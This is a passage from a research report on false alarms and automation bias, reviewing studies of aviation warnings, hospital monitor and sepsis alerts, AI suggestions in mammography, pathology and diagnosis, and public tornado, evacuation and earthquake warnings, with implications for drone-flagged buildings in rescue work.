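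The FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash, with settings adjusted to reduce false alerts. Controllers still received about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have received roughly 16,000 in the two and a half years before the crash. At ten seconds each, checking them all would have taken about 45 hours, which would have been worth it for even a modest chance of preventing such an accident. But after checking thousands of nuisance alarms, controllers might not have looked at a real one.

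### The stall warning on Air France 447

The FAA silenced a warning at Guam because it sounded too often. On Air France flight 447, the stall warning sounded correctly but stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

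France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published its final report in 2012. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls then raised the nose. The stall warning sounded briefly at first and later for 54 seconds continuously, but neither pilot mentioned it, and the aircraft stayed nose-up.

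The warning then stopped because the measured speed had become invalid. When the measured speed was below 60 knots, the aircraft's computers ignored the sensors that detect a stall, even in flight. When the pilot later took the correct action and pushed the nose down, the speed readings became valid again and the warning returned, whereas holding the nose up could keep it silent.

This may have misled the pilot into raising the nose again, but the recorders do not show what he was thinking. Even if it did, that would not explain why the crew did not respond during the first 54 seconds. The BEA suggested several possible reasons, including limited training in recognising stalls, early warnings so brief that they could have seemed false, and confusion between a stall and flying too fast. It recommended that regulators review how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds.

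When an alarm is silent, the system may have found no danger or may have no usable data, and a crew under pressure may not know which. A drone could present the same problem if smoke or a neighbouring building hides a wall from its camera. The building should then appear on the team's map as "not assessed", because without a flag it would look safer than it is.

### Conditions that set aviation apart

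The European recordings contain about one first TCAS resolution advisory for every 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every nine years. Such a pilot is unlikely to tire of false alarms, and depends on training rather than experience to know what to do. Guam's controllers, in contrast, received more nuisance alarms in one day than most pilots receive resolution advisories in a career.

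Aviation authorities also decide in advance how crews must respond. The people who write the rule have time to consider the probabilities and the consequences of each error, so a pilot with five seconds to respond does not have to. The weak responses in Europe suggest that the rule is only useful if crews practise it.

Recorders let investigators find out afterwards which alert was given and what people did. Most disaster response teams have no comparable record. Even with a recording, though, investigators cannot tell whether the danger was real if the manoeuvre succeeded, just as they cannot tell whether a propped-up wall would otherwise have fallen.

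Perhaps the most important difference is how much time the crew has. The pilots in the simulated engine fire could have checked other instruments before acting on the false message. With TCAS, a crew that stops to check may use up the time it needs to avoid a collision. A rescue team outside a flagged building usually has at least a few minutes, so it can often look at the evidence before acting, as a controller can.

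## How do clinicians respond to alarms and computer-flagged findings?

Hospital staff can usually check a flag before acting on it, but some receive hundreds a day. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or another vital sign crosses a limit. Other software warns that a patient may have a dangerous infection, marks suspicious areas on a scan or suggests a diagnosis. Nurses often respond slowly to monitors that sound all day. When software makes a suggestion about a single case, doctors often accept it even if it is wrong.

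### The volume of bedside alarms

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. Monitors for 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

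Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm disturbances against the stored heart tracings, blood pressure readings and medical records, and judged 88.8% of them false. Drew and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but this report would describe it as a positive predictive value of about 11%.

| Alarm | Number checked | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and stops pumping) | 158 | 32% |
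| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a dangerous fast rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (no beat for three seconds) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (usually harmless) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (an abnormal slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

About two in three alarms for ventricular fibrillation were true, compared with one in 30 for ventricular bradycardia, so nurses have good reason to treat these alarms differently.

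One patient produced 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked. This patient's heartbeat was faint in six of the seven recorded signals, and the software failed to count beats that were clear in the seventh. But even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false.

A true alarm may not need a response either. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, and under guidelines, shorter episodes do not warrant drug treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. A nurse would have had to check roughly 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms to find one of these 12.

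Hospital researchers call an alarm "actionable" if someone should act on it. A non-actionable alarm may be false, or true but unimportant, like many of the nuisance alerts that air traffic controllers receive.

The hospital's settings caused many of the non-actionable alarms. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, at or just above the standard alarm limit of 130, but the nurse did not raise the limit. The monitor also kept reporting a persistent irregular rhythm, and it gave an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The hospital had also changed the alert for accelerated ventricular rhythm, for which guidelines recommend no treatment, from the manufacturer's silent message to a sound.

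Many alarms also stop by themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* describes a Kenyan newborn unit where devices that measure blood oxygen and pulse gave 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding each alarm would have silenced most of them, but it would also have delayed the warning for every real emergency.

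### Nurses' response times

Counting false alarms does not show how they affect nurses. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children in intensive care and on a general ward. Among the alarms about a child's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ward needed no action. Most of the intensive care alarms that needed no action were not false, since 76% of the alarms there described the child's state correctly.

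The researchers selected alarms that could have signalled a life-threatening problem and that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms for the same child in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: minutes until nurses had answered half | Intensive care: minutes until 90% | Ward: minutes until half | Ward: minutes until 90% |
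|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the median response time rose from under two minutes to 16 minutes. On the ward, the median did not rise steadily, but the slowest responses became much slower. The bottom row for intensive care contains only 27 alarms. The two higher groups did not differ significantly from each other in either place.

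The cry-wolf effect would produce this pattern, but so could other things. A nurse may be slow because another patient needs help. A nurse who has just examined a child may know that the next alarm is probably caused by another loose sensor. The study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. Four of the nurses said they had responded faster because they were being filmed, so ordinary responses may be slower.

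In a later study by Bonafide and others, responses took over 10 minutes on average and less than 1% of alarms were actionable, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists influences on response times in this research, including how long the nurse had been working, how severe the child's condition was and how many patients the nurse had.

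A slow response to an alarm may be reasonable rather than a sign of under-trust. If one ward alarm in 100 is actionable, going to the room at once is worthwhile only if arriving late at a real emergency is more than 99 times as bad as making an unneeded trip. That is surely true when a child has stopped breathing, but it may not be for a slightly low oxygen reading that a nurse has seen 20 times that morning. Bonafide and colleagues did not measure how much harm the delays caused, so their study cannot show whether the nurses were too slow.

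### The weak evidence on alarm fatigue

Clinicians use the term "alarm fatigue" for a reduced response to alarms after many false or unimportant ones. It became a public concern in the United States in 2010, when newspapers reported a patient's death in a well-known hospital. According to Drew and colleagues, the monitor gave several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

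Deaths from alarm fatigue are hard to count. Shah and Senapati (2026), in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, cite 566 alarm-related deaths reported to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration from 2005 to 2010, but an alarm-related death need not involve alarm fatigue. For example, Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, mention a patient whose alarms someone had turned off after an operation and nobody had turned back on, so the nurses had no alarm to ignore.

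Researchers do not agree on what alarm fatigue is. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many described it only loosely or did not define it. The paper proposes a definition in which repeated exposure to alarms leads to sensory overload, emotional strain and reduced responsiveness. Because this combines a cause, a feeling and a behaviour, a nurse who is exhausted by alarms but answers each one promptly meets only part of the definition, as does a nurse who calmly ignores them. The definition also assumes that the alarms cause the slow response, which is what studies need to test.

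Studies measure alarm fatigue just as inconsistently. Michels and colleagues list 27 uses of a measure of alarm fatigue, of which 16 were questionnaires and only six were observations or direct measurements. Studies disagreed about whether experienced nurses have more or less alarm fatigue and whether it is worse at night. Bråberg and colleagues' review of 13 studies of intensive care nurses also relies largely on what nurses reported. In one of these studies, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Such answers show that nurses consider the problem serious, but they don't measure how often nurses miss a real emergency. Neither review excluded studies for poor quality.

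*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual on managing alarms and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the signs, and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Silencing an alarm without investigating counted as ineffective. This standard is reasonable, but it does not show whether the change made any patient safer.

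### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients need antibiotics quickly. Its early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many less dangerous illnesses. Hospitals therefore use software that searches patients' records for combinations of signs and alerts staff when the risk seems high.

Two well-known studies of sepsis alerts seem to conflict. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of a sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. The model missed most patients who developed sepsis, and most of its alerts were for patients without it. In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues published a study of TREWS, a different system, in five hospitals. Patients with sepsis were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

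The studies examined different software and asked different questions, so they do not contradict each other. Wong and colleagues measured how well Epic's model distinguished patients with sepsis from the rest. Adams and colleagues compared patients according to how clinicians responded to an alert. Epic has since revised its model, so the 2021 result describes an older version.

The lower death rate after confirmed alerts does not by itself show that TREWS saved lives, because clinicians may confirm alerts more often on wards where patients would do better anyway. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis each trigger an alert that has no effect on their treatment. Half are on well-staffed wards, where 10% die, and half are on overstretched wards, where 20% die.

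| Invented figures | Well-staffed wards | Overstretched wards | All wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a confirmed alert | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Deaths among them | 40 (10%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (13.3%) |
| Patients with an unconfirmed alert | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Deaths among them | 10 (10%) | 60 (20%) | 70 (17.5%) |

Confirmed alerts seem to reduce the death rate by about four percentage points, even though they have no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were, but adjustment cannot remove the influence of unrecorded differences.

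Timing can also distort the comparison. If a patient dies an hour after the alert, before anyone has confirmed it, the death counts against unconfirmed alerts unless researchers exclude such early deaths. If clinicians confirm alerts fastest for the sickest patients, the bias could run in the opposite direction and make a useful alert look worthless or even harmful.

Hospitals could avoid these problems by choosing at random which wards see the alerts, while the software runs silently on the others. Researchers would then compare all patients in the two groups of wards, whether or not anyone confirmed an alert. They would need to include patients without sepsis, because some of them receive unnecessary antibiotics after a false alert. Adams and colleagues compared only patients who had sepsis.

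Finding a problem earlier does not always lead to a better outcome. Shaw, Shaw and Janes (2026), in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, reviewed 67 studies of wearable devices that monitor patients continuously. The devices consistently helped staff recognise deterioration earlier, but had mixed effects on length of stay and transfers to intensive care. Staff also had to deal with more alarms.

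### Prompts on mammograms

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Software can mark areas that may show cancer, and the specialist who reads the image decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The older prompting tools were designed only to draw attention to areas that readers might overlook. Readers were not supposed to reverse a decision to recall a woman because the software had marked nothing.

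Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, drew on their own research on these prompts. Earlier studies had found that, on average, the software helped or made no difference. The team's analysis showed that it reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by other readers on other cases, which an average can hide. If prompts help readers find ten extra cancers of a common kind but cause them to miss three of a rarer kind that they would otherwise have found, the total rises by seven, but women with the rarer kind are worse off.

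Some readers made more errors even though they said they distrusted the software. Alberdi and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Readers have to consider each false prompt, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. If a true prompt appears among many obviously false ones, they may dismiss it with the others. They may also learn, correctly, that an area without a prompt is usually healthy, and so search it less carefully.

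The software can also change how much evidence a reader requires before recalling a woman. A reader who might otherwise recall her because of a slightly suspicious area may wait to see whether a prompt appears, and not recall her if none does. A screening service can recall only a limited number of women, so readers who recall more women because of prompts may require stronger evidence for findings without a prompt.

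Alberdi and colleagues also found that readers relied more on the software when a cancer was hard to detect. People can distrust a tool in general and still follow it when they have little other evidence, as those who followed the evacuation robot may have done. These readers were not complacent, so training them to be less complacent would not solve this problem.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography and pathology

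Newer software often suggests an answer instead of just marking an area. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with categories that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate when the suggested category was wrong, though the most experienced were misled least.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 microscope images of tissue. The pathologists first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an estimate from an AI system. Both times, they had limited time for half of the images.

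The experts were more accurate overall with the system, but they also had an automation bias rate of about 7%. This rate counts cases in which an expert was right alone and then accepted a wrong suggestion. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, because people who judge the same image twice often give different answers, and no group repeated the task without the system.

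The researchers also looked for anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number just seen. A common measure is the weight of advice, (F − I)/(A − I), where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If an expert first says 40%, the software says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

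Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Its influence increased under time pressure. They interpret this as anchoring bias, but giving the two estimates similar weight could be sensible. If the estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them is best. If the software's typical error is instead half as large as the expert's, the best weight on the software's estimate is 0.8, so an expert who gives it 0.5 relies on it too little.

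Cases where experts were right on their own but then accepted a wrong suggestion are therefore better evidence of over-trust. Experts depended less on the system if they had more professional experience or were more confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident while using the system depended on it more, so a pathologist's confidence in an answer is a poor sign that they have checked it independently.

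### Faulty advice from language models

Doctors can now ask a language model for a diagnosis and receive a fluent explanation with it. In a randomised trial from 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave written cases and advice from such a model to physicians who had all been trained to use AI. For one group, the advice in some cases contained deliberate errors. That group reasoned less accurately about the diagnoses than the group whose advice had no deliberate errors.

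The researchers assigned physicians to the groups at random, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the result. It is less clear how many physicians the faulty advice misled. Suppose physicians would score 70% alone and 85% with good advice. If they recognised and ignored all the faulty advice, they would still score 70%, and the groups would differ by 15 points even though nobody had followed a wrong suggestion. A third group without advice would show how much of the difference came from physicians accepting errors and how much from losing useful help.

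The trial suggests that general training in AI is not enough to make faulty advice harmless. It cannot show how often such errors would occur in a clinic, because the researchers inserted them deliberately. Written cases also rule out many of the ways a doctor could catch an error, such as examining the patient or ordering another test.

### Why monitors and labels have different effects

One reason for the difference is effort. Answering an alarm interrupts a nurse's other work, whereas accepting a suggested percentage saves a pathologist work. The wish to save effort can therefore make people respond too little to alarms and accept labels too readily.

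Clinicians also notice false alarms more often than wrong labels. A nurse who enters the room usually learns within seconds that the patient is fine, and this may happen many times in a shift, while a doctor who accepts a wrong label may learn of the mistake months later or never. Because labels are right more often than most monitor alarms, clinicians are partly justified in trusting them more.

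The two kinds of message also contain different information. In the hospital that Bonafide and colleagues studied, most alarms sent a text to the nurse's phone with only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse had to go and look to learn anything about the patient. A label gives a complete answer, and a doctor has to do more work to find a reason to reject it.

Clinicians can respond quickly to severe alarms even when alarms are frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish emergency departments. At the two busier ones, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds, compared with 132 seconds for less severe ones.

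Staff responded more slowly when there were more alarms, but only slightly so for severe alarms. The median response time rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour for severe alarms, and by one second for every 4.8 for less severe ones. An increase of 250 alarms an hour, roughly the difference between the quietest and busiest times for technical alarms, would add about two seconds to the response to severe alarms and 52 seconds to the response to the others.

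The departments had a monitor screen beside each team's workstation and a distinct sound for each level of severity, which may have helped staff decide quickly. But staff confirm an alarm just by pressing a button, which they can do without examining the patient. Johansson and colleagues could not determine how many alarms were false. Some of the 20 staff members they interviewed said their coworkers ignored alarms when busy, while others believed everyone still reacted quickly to severe ones.

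Clinicians do not always follow labels too readily either. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, which is too little if the advice is as good as their own judgement. Sepsis alerts are another exception. Each concerns a single patient, but staff are likely to treat them like monitor alarms if most are false and each requires blood tests and a decision about antibiotics.

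If the explanations Alberdi and colleagues propose for mammography prompts are right, the same reader might dismiss a true prompt because so many others are false and also search less carefully where there is no prompt.

Drone flags could have either effect, depending on how people receive them. A rescue team that must interrupt its search for each of 270 flags, 180 of them false, is in much the same position as a nurse on a noisy ward. An engineer reviewing photographs that software has already labelled "stable" or "high risk" is more like the pathologist, and may accept a wrong label because it saves the work of examining the building.

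## How do emergency managers and the public respond to warnings that may prove false?

A hospital monitor alerts the nurse directly, but a forecaster or emergency manager usually decides whether to warn the public, and each resident then decides whether to act. The official has to choose one threshold for issuing a warning to everyone, although residents face very different dangers. For example, a tornado that people could survive in a basement may kill people in a mobile home.

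### False alarms in tornado warnings

Much of the research on residents concerns tornado warnings in the United States. National Weather Service forecasters issue these when someone has seen a tornado or one seems about to form. The service tracks its errors with the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are not followed by a tornado. This ratio is 100% minus the positive predictive value, and is different from the false positive rate.

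*False alarms and close calls* (Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues, 2007) reports that 76% of tornado warnings were false alarms in 2003. The share was 73% in 2011 and 70% in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Forecasters achieved the drop between 2011 and 2015 by raising the threshold for issuing warnings rather than by forecasting better, so they also missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover.

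Barnes and colleagues argue that the official measure misstates how many warnings are false. A warning counts as a false alarm if a tornado touches down just outside the warned area or just after the warning expires, though residents who saw the tornado might not consider the warning false.

Even when a warning is correct, though, the tornado usually misses any particular house. Suppose a warning covers 300 square miles, 30% of such warnings are followed by a tornado, and each tornado damages 1.5 square miles. A particular house in the warned area then has a 0.15% chance of being damaged. By the rule for acting, taking shelter is still worthwhile if being caught unprotected is more than about 670 times as bad as spending a quarter of an hour in the basement unnecessarily.

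### Three studies that disagree

Researchers disagree about whether false alarms make residents less likely to act. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries in areas with different false alarm ratios. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done in a recent storm. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the southeastern states, where most U.S. tornado deaths have occurred.

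| | Simmons and Sutter | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | 804 telephone interviews after 17 weather events, 2008–2010 | Online surveys of 4,162 people in 12 states, 2016 |
| Measure of false alarms | Local ratio, over several areas and periods | County ratio over three years | County ratio over five years |
| Outcome | Deaths and injuries | Reported action within the past month | Reported action after an earlier alert |
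| Result | 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries for each standard deviation | Odds of acting about 18% lower for each ten percentage points | No significant effect |

The 18% in the table is a fall in the odds of acting, and the fall in the share of people who act is smaller. If 80% of people would act in one county, about 77% would act in a county where the ratio was ten points higher. The effect on taking shelter was stronger. The odds that a person sheltered instead of doing nothing fell by about 39% for each ten-point rise in the ratio.

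Trainor and colleagues call their result the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarm ratios and what people do, but they urge considerable caution. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65, compared with 13% of the population in the counties surveyed. The interviews covered only 17 counties, so there were at most 17 false alarm ratios to compare. If people in one county responded alike for some other reason, such as a well-known local forecaster, the result would look more certain than it was.

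Simmons and Sutter compared many more places, but they did not observe how anyone responded to the warnings. Deaths also depend on how well houses are built and whether people are asleep when the tornado arrives. The study adjusted for other influences on casualties, but areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways it did not account for.

Lim and colleagues' estimate is precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. Judging by their standard errors, a ten-point rise in the ratio could lower the odds of acting by at most about 6%, with 95% confidence. The corresponding range for Trainor and colleagues is about 6% to 29%, so the two ranges barely overlap.

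### Possible reasons for the disagreement

One possible reason is that few of the people Lim and colleagues studied lived in counties with a low false alarm ratio. The participants' counties had an average ratio of about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. If people stop responding mainly as the ratio rises from 50% to 80%, the effect would hardly show in a sample where most ratios are above 80%.

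The ratios are also imprecise. Each county received an average of about 12.6 warnings over the five years, so a single tornado could change a county's ratio by eight percentage points. Such random variation tends to hide a real effect. It probably affected Trainor and colleagues' results too, since they used only three years of warnings.

Memory may also matter. Trainor and colleagues asked about a storm from the past few weeks, and a tornado had touched down in most of the 17 events. Lim and colleagues asked about an earlier alert that some participants may have remembered poorly.

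Deaths can also reveal a change in behavior that is hard to see in a survey. Suppose 80% of people act on warnings and deaths occur only among those who don't. If the share who act falls to 77%, the unprotected group grows from 20% to 23%, and deaths rise by 15%. A drop of three percentage points could therefore produce an increase in deaths like the one Simmons and Sutter found, although they measured the false-alarm ratio in standard deviations, and one standard deviation may not equal ten percentage points.

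The most likely explanation is a modest cry-wolf effect that is hard to detect in some samples. But the ratio could instead reflect some other trait of a county that makes people less likely to shelter.

### What residents believe about false alarms

A cry-wolf effect should depend on people noticing false alarms, but neither survey found that residents knew how common these alarms were. Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how common false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10. About 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false, and people's ratings did not predict whether they acted.

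On a scale from 0 to 100, participants in the southeastern surveys put the frequency at 39 on average, and their answers had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with the true county ratio. Lim and colleagues treat the 39 as an estimate of 39%, but the top of the scale meant "certainly", so some people may have given an impression instead of a percentage.

These participants were more likely to have acted if they thought false alarms were frequent, with the odds about 8% higher for each ten points on the scale. They were also more likely to have acted if they thought alerts were accurate, which seems contradictory. This may be because people who take warnings seriously notice false alarms more. For example, a family that spent 20 minutes sheltering in a bathroom is more likely to learn and remember that the warning was false than a family that ignored the siren. The 8% difference is therefore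 weak evidence that false alarms make people more careful.

What people say they would do is also weak evidence, because they may respond differently to a real tornado. In the same surveys, 58% said that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. Some respondents may have agreed with both statements. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intended response to a hypothetical tornado.

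### Consequences for the warning threshold

Forecasters have to set a threshold for issuing warnings despite this uncertainty. Lim and colleagues found no clear evidence that false alarms make people complacent, so they advise forecasters who are undecided to issue the warning. The higher threshold that forecasters adopted after 2011 reflects the concern that false alarms do have this effect.

Simmons and Sutter estimate that false alarms and warning times affect casualties by about the same amount, which suggests that neither change would save many lives. If forecasters issued fewer false alarms, they would also detect fewer tornadoes in time, and the two effects would roughly cancel out. To reduce casualties, forecasters would have to distinguish dangerous storms from harmless ones more accurately.

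### Repeated hurricane evacuations

Evacuating for a hurricane is far more disruptive than spending a few minutes in a basement, so false alarms might do more to discourage people from heeding later warnings. In July and September 1996, Hurricanes Bertha and Fran each prompted an evacuation of the South Carolina coast, then made landfall in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) presents research by Dow and Susan Cutter on how residents responded to Fran after the earlier false alarm.

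According to Trainor and colleagues, Dow and Cutter found no significant cry-wolf effect. The first unnecessary evacuation did little to change people's decisions about the second. Residents seemed less concerned about the earlier false alarm than about whether an official order suited their own circumstances.

This is reassuring, but the residents had experienced only one recent false alarm. They could also see that officials had good reason to worry, because Bertha struck the neighbouring state. People can take a near miss like this as evidence of danger.

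Residents of Carnation, a small town in Washington State, had no such evidence. The alarm meant to warn them of an upstream dam failure went off repeatedly when nothing was wrong. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found almost nobody else there. One resident said she would now wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real.

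A few interviews in one town cannot show how common this reaction is, but the contrast with South Carolina suggests that the reason for a false alarm matters. Many people make this distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. But these definitions did not predict who took action, so it has not been shown that people forgive a false alarm more easily when they understand its cause.

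### Warnings that state a probability

An official who issues a simple warning has already decided how much risk is acceptable. If the official states a probability instead, each person can decide that for themselves. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested whether stating a probability leads to better decisions.

In one experiment, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of imaginary money, and not salting cost $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing, so the best policy was to salt whenever the probability of freezing was above 20%. A computer gave everyone advice, but it recommended salting more readily to some groups than to others, so the groups had different numbers of false alarms. Some participants also saw the probability of freezing. The experiment involved 354 people, according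 to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

People made worse decisions when the advice produced very many or very few false alarms. Avoiding almost all false alarms meant not recommending salting on many nights when it was worthwhile. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how well they decided. People followed the advice more often and made better decisions when it included the probability.

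The same researchers had already used a similar task in which salting was worthwhile when the probability was above 17%. Students who saw a probability salted on 77% of the nights when they should have and 16% of the nights when they should not have, compared with 70% and 26% for students who did not see one. Some of the students without a probability received the computer's recommendations, but these did not improve their decisions. Nearly 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, and students abandoned the computer's advice after about three nights on average.

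Stating the probability of freezing had a disadvantage when it was between 17% and 23%, because students who saw the number salted less often than those who did not. They apparently thought a 20% chance was too small to justify spending $1,000, although it was above the threshold for salting. In a further experiment, students who received both the probability and a recommendation made fewer errors than students who saw only a temperature forecast.

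These experiments isolate the effect of false alarms better than the tornado studies do, because the researchers controlled the other conditions. But the students risked only imaginary money and a small chance of a prize. They also had time to think about each decision, unlike someone who hears a tornado siren at night.

### Mistaken alerts from officials

A false warning can result from a faulty measurement, a person's mistake or a fault in sending the message. Residents usually cannot tell which of these caused it.

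On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency told people across the state that a ballistic missile was approaching and that the alert was not a drill. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, investigated and published its report that April. No sensor had detected a missile. A supervisor had begun an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message that included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert said he had believed the attack was real, while his colleagues understood that it was an exercise.

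The error therefore lay in human judgement, but the agency had made it easy to commit. One person could send a live alert without anyone else's approval, and the software showed similar confirmation prompts for tests and real alerts. The agency also hadn't prepared a message to cancel a false alarm. A missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so a second person would have had time to check the alert.

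As wildfires burned around Los Angeles on 9 January 2025, county officials prepared an evacuation warning for people near the Kenneth Fire, on the county's western edge. It went to phones across the whole county, which has nearly 10 million residents. Robert Garcia, a member of Congress from the area, reported in May 2025 that an official had marked the correct area, but the alerting software had failed to pass it on, probably because of a network problem, and had not alerted the official to the failure. The message mentioned only "your area", so people many miles from the fire could not tell that it wasn't meant for them.

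Two nights before it sent a warning to millions of people who did not need it, the same county was late in ordering some residents to evacuate. The Eaton Fire began in the early evening of 7 January, but the county did not order people in western Altadena to leave until about 3:25 the next morning. Almost everyone who died in the fire was in that part of the town. Firefighters already knew about the fire, so the delay was mainly a failure of judgement and organisation. An independent review for the county, published by the consultancy McChrystal Group in September 2025, blamed outdated policies, inconsistent practices and poor communications rather than a single mistake.

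Earthquake early warning leaves no time for an official to decide whether to send an alert. Sensors near the earthquake's source detect its first, faster waves, and software estimates its size and location. Phones farther away can then get an alert a few seconds before the strong shaking arrives. If the system waits for more data, its estimate improves, but the people closest to the earthquake lose their warning.

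On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the early warning system for the US West Coast, reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The US Geological Survey, which runs the system, withdrew the report. The error was in detecting the earthquake, and the alert reached phones as designed. A human reviewer might have caught the error, but would also have delayed every true alert until it was useless. People who receive such an alert should usually take cover without checking whether it is true, because dropping under a table takes little time or effort.

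### Residents and trained responders

Rescue teams differ from these residents in several ways that limit how far the research applies to drone flags. First, they may receive warnings much more often. The southeastern counties received about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years, while a drone may flag 270 buildings in a single survey. Even if Lim and colleagues are right that false alarms do not make residents complacent, rescuers could still come to ignore flags, as nurses may ignore monitors that sound all day.

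False alarms also have different consequences for residents and rescuers. Participants in the southeastern surveys said they mostly felt relief and gratitude when a tornado did not come, and were no angrier than they had been during the warning. Rescuers who stay out of a stable building because of a false alarm may later learn that someone died inside while they waited. They have more reason to resent the alarm, and studies of residents cannot show how this would affect their response to the next alarm.

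The finding that people's perceived false alarm ratios poorly match the actual ones is more likely to apply to rescuers, because search and rescue training does not cover how earlier flags turned out.

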